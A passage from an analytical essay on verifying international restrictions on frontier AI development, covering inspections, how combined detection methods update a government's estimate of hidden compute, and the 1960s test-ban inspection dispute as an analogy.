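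Interviews require the government's cooperation, since it decides whom inspectors may meet and what happens to those people later. The AI Futures Project expects technology to make interviews far more reliable. An author wrote that by 2040 everyone in the scenario can be very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to better tools such as lie detectors and ways to check AI use without exposing private data. In the same discussion, an author put the odds of such lie detectors at about two in three once AI matches top human experts, and said that the plan did not depend on them. These replies are consistent only if other methods would be good enough. The project thinks detection would be very likely even without the new tools, though it is less sure of this. An estimate made today should not assume a working lie detector.

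*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers people and their work as well as chips. It lists 28 verification mechanisms, grouped by target: covert projects, declared high-risk organizations, the use of declared chips, and general non-proliferation. Within each group, it ranks the mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. These rankings help in deciding which mechanisms to fund, but they don't provide a probability for the formula for p.

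#### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several detection methods so that each covers the weaknesses of others. Three methods that each detected a project 30 percent of the time would together detect it 66 percent of the time if they failed independently. But a state that can close its airspace, restrict travel and watch its own citizens would weaken all three at once, so the combined rate would be closer to 30 percent.

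The combined figure determines how reassuring an unsuccessful search should be. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a hidden site large enough for a forbidden run. If its methods have a 60 percent chance of finding such a site each year, two years without a discovery should lower that estimate to about 4 percent. If they have only a 10 percent chance each year, the estimate should fall to 17 percent. If inspectors have visited only sites on the list, the estimate should stay at 20 percent, however many visits they made.

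Access to other sites would improve an estimate of run time mainly by lowering the maximum plausible size of an undeclared cluster. If a search would probably have found a cluster of 100,000 H100e but found none, such a cluster is less likely to exist. How much the maximum falls depends on the search's detection rate, which researchers could measure by testing a search team against sites whose locations the organizers knew.

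### How many inspections are enough

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s depended on agreeing on a number of this kind. Seismologists could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, had offered two or three.

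Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, an invented figure, and one of them was a secret test. Seven random visits would have a 7 percent chance of finding it, and three would have a 3 percent chance, though inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors rather than random ones. No calculation sets the threshold for sufficiency between three visits and seven. Choosing between them was the political judgment about tolerable doubt described in War on the Rocks, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

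Negotiators on AI would face the same choice with less evidence. A seismograph at least shows that something happened at a certain place and time. The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that under nuclear deterrence, radar would show that missiles were in the air, while under an AI agreement, the alarm might be a divided panel of experts concluding that a violation may have occurred. It also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle such a dispute before one side destroys the other's data centers. In the scenario's example, a disagreement over a new training method goes to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until one gives way.

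That objection matters for the estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent, which counts chips that China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence. Much smaller diversions might still leave ambiguous evidence. A government willing to demand an inspection on a weak suspicion would leave less room for diversion, but it would also make more false accusations and intrude more on places that have nothing to do with AI. Wasil and colleagues expect countries' tolerance for such intrusion to depend on how much they distrust each other and how seriously they take the risks of AI. One of Plan A's authors replied to the review that the project had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and for now would leave governments to handle disputes case by case.
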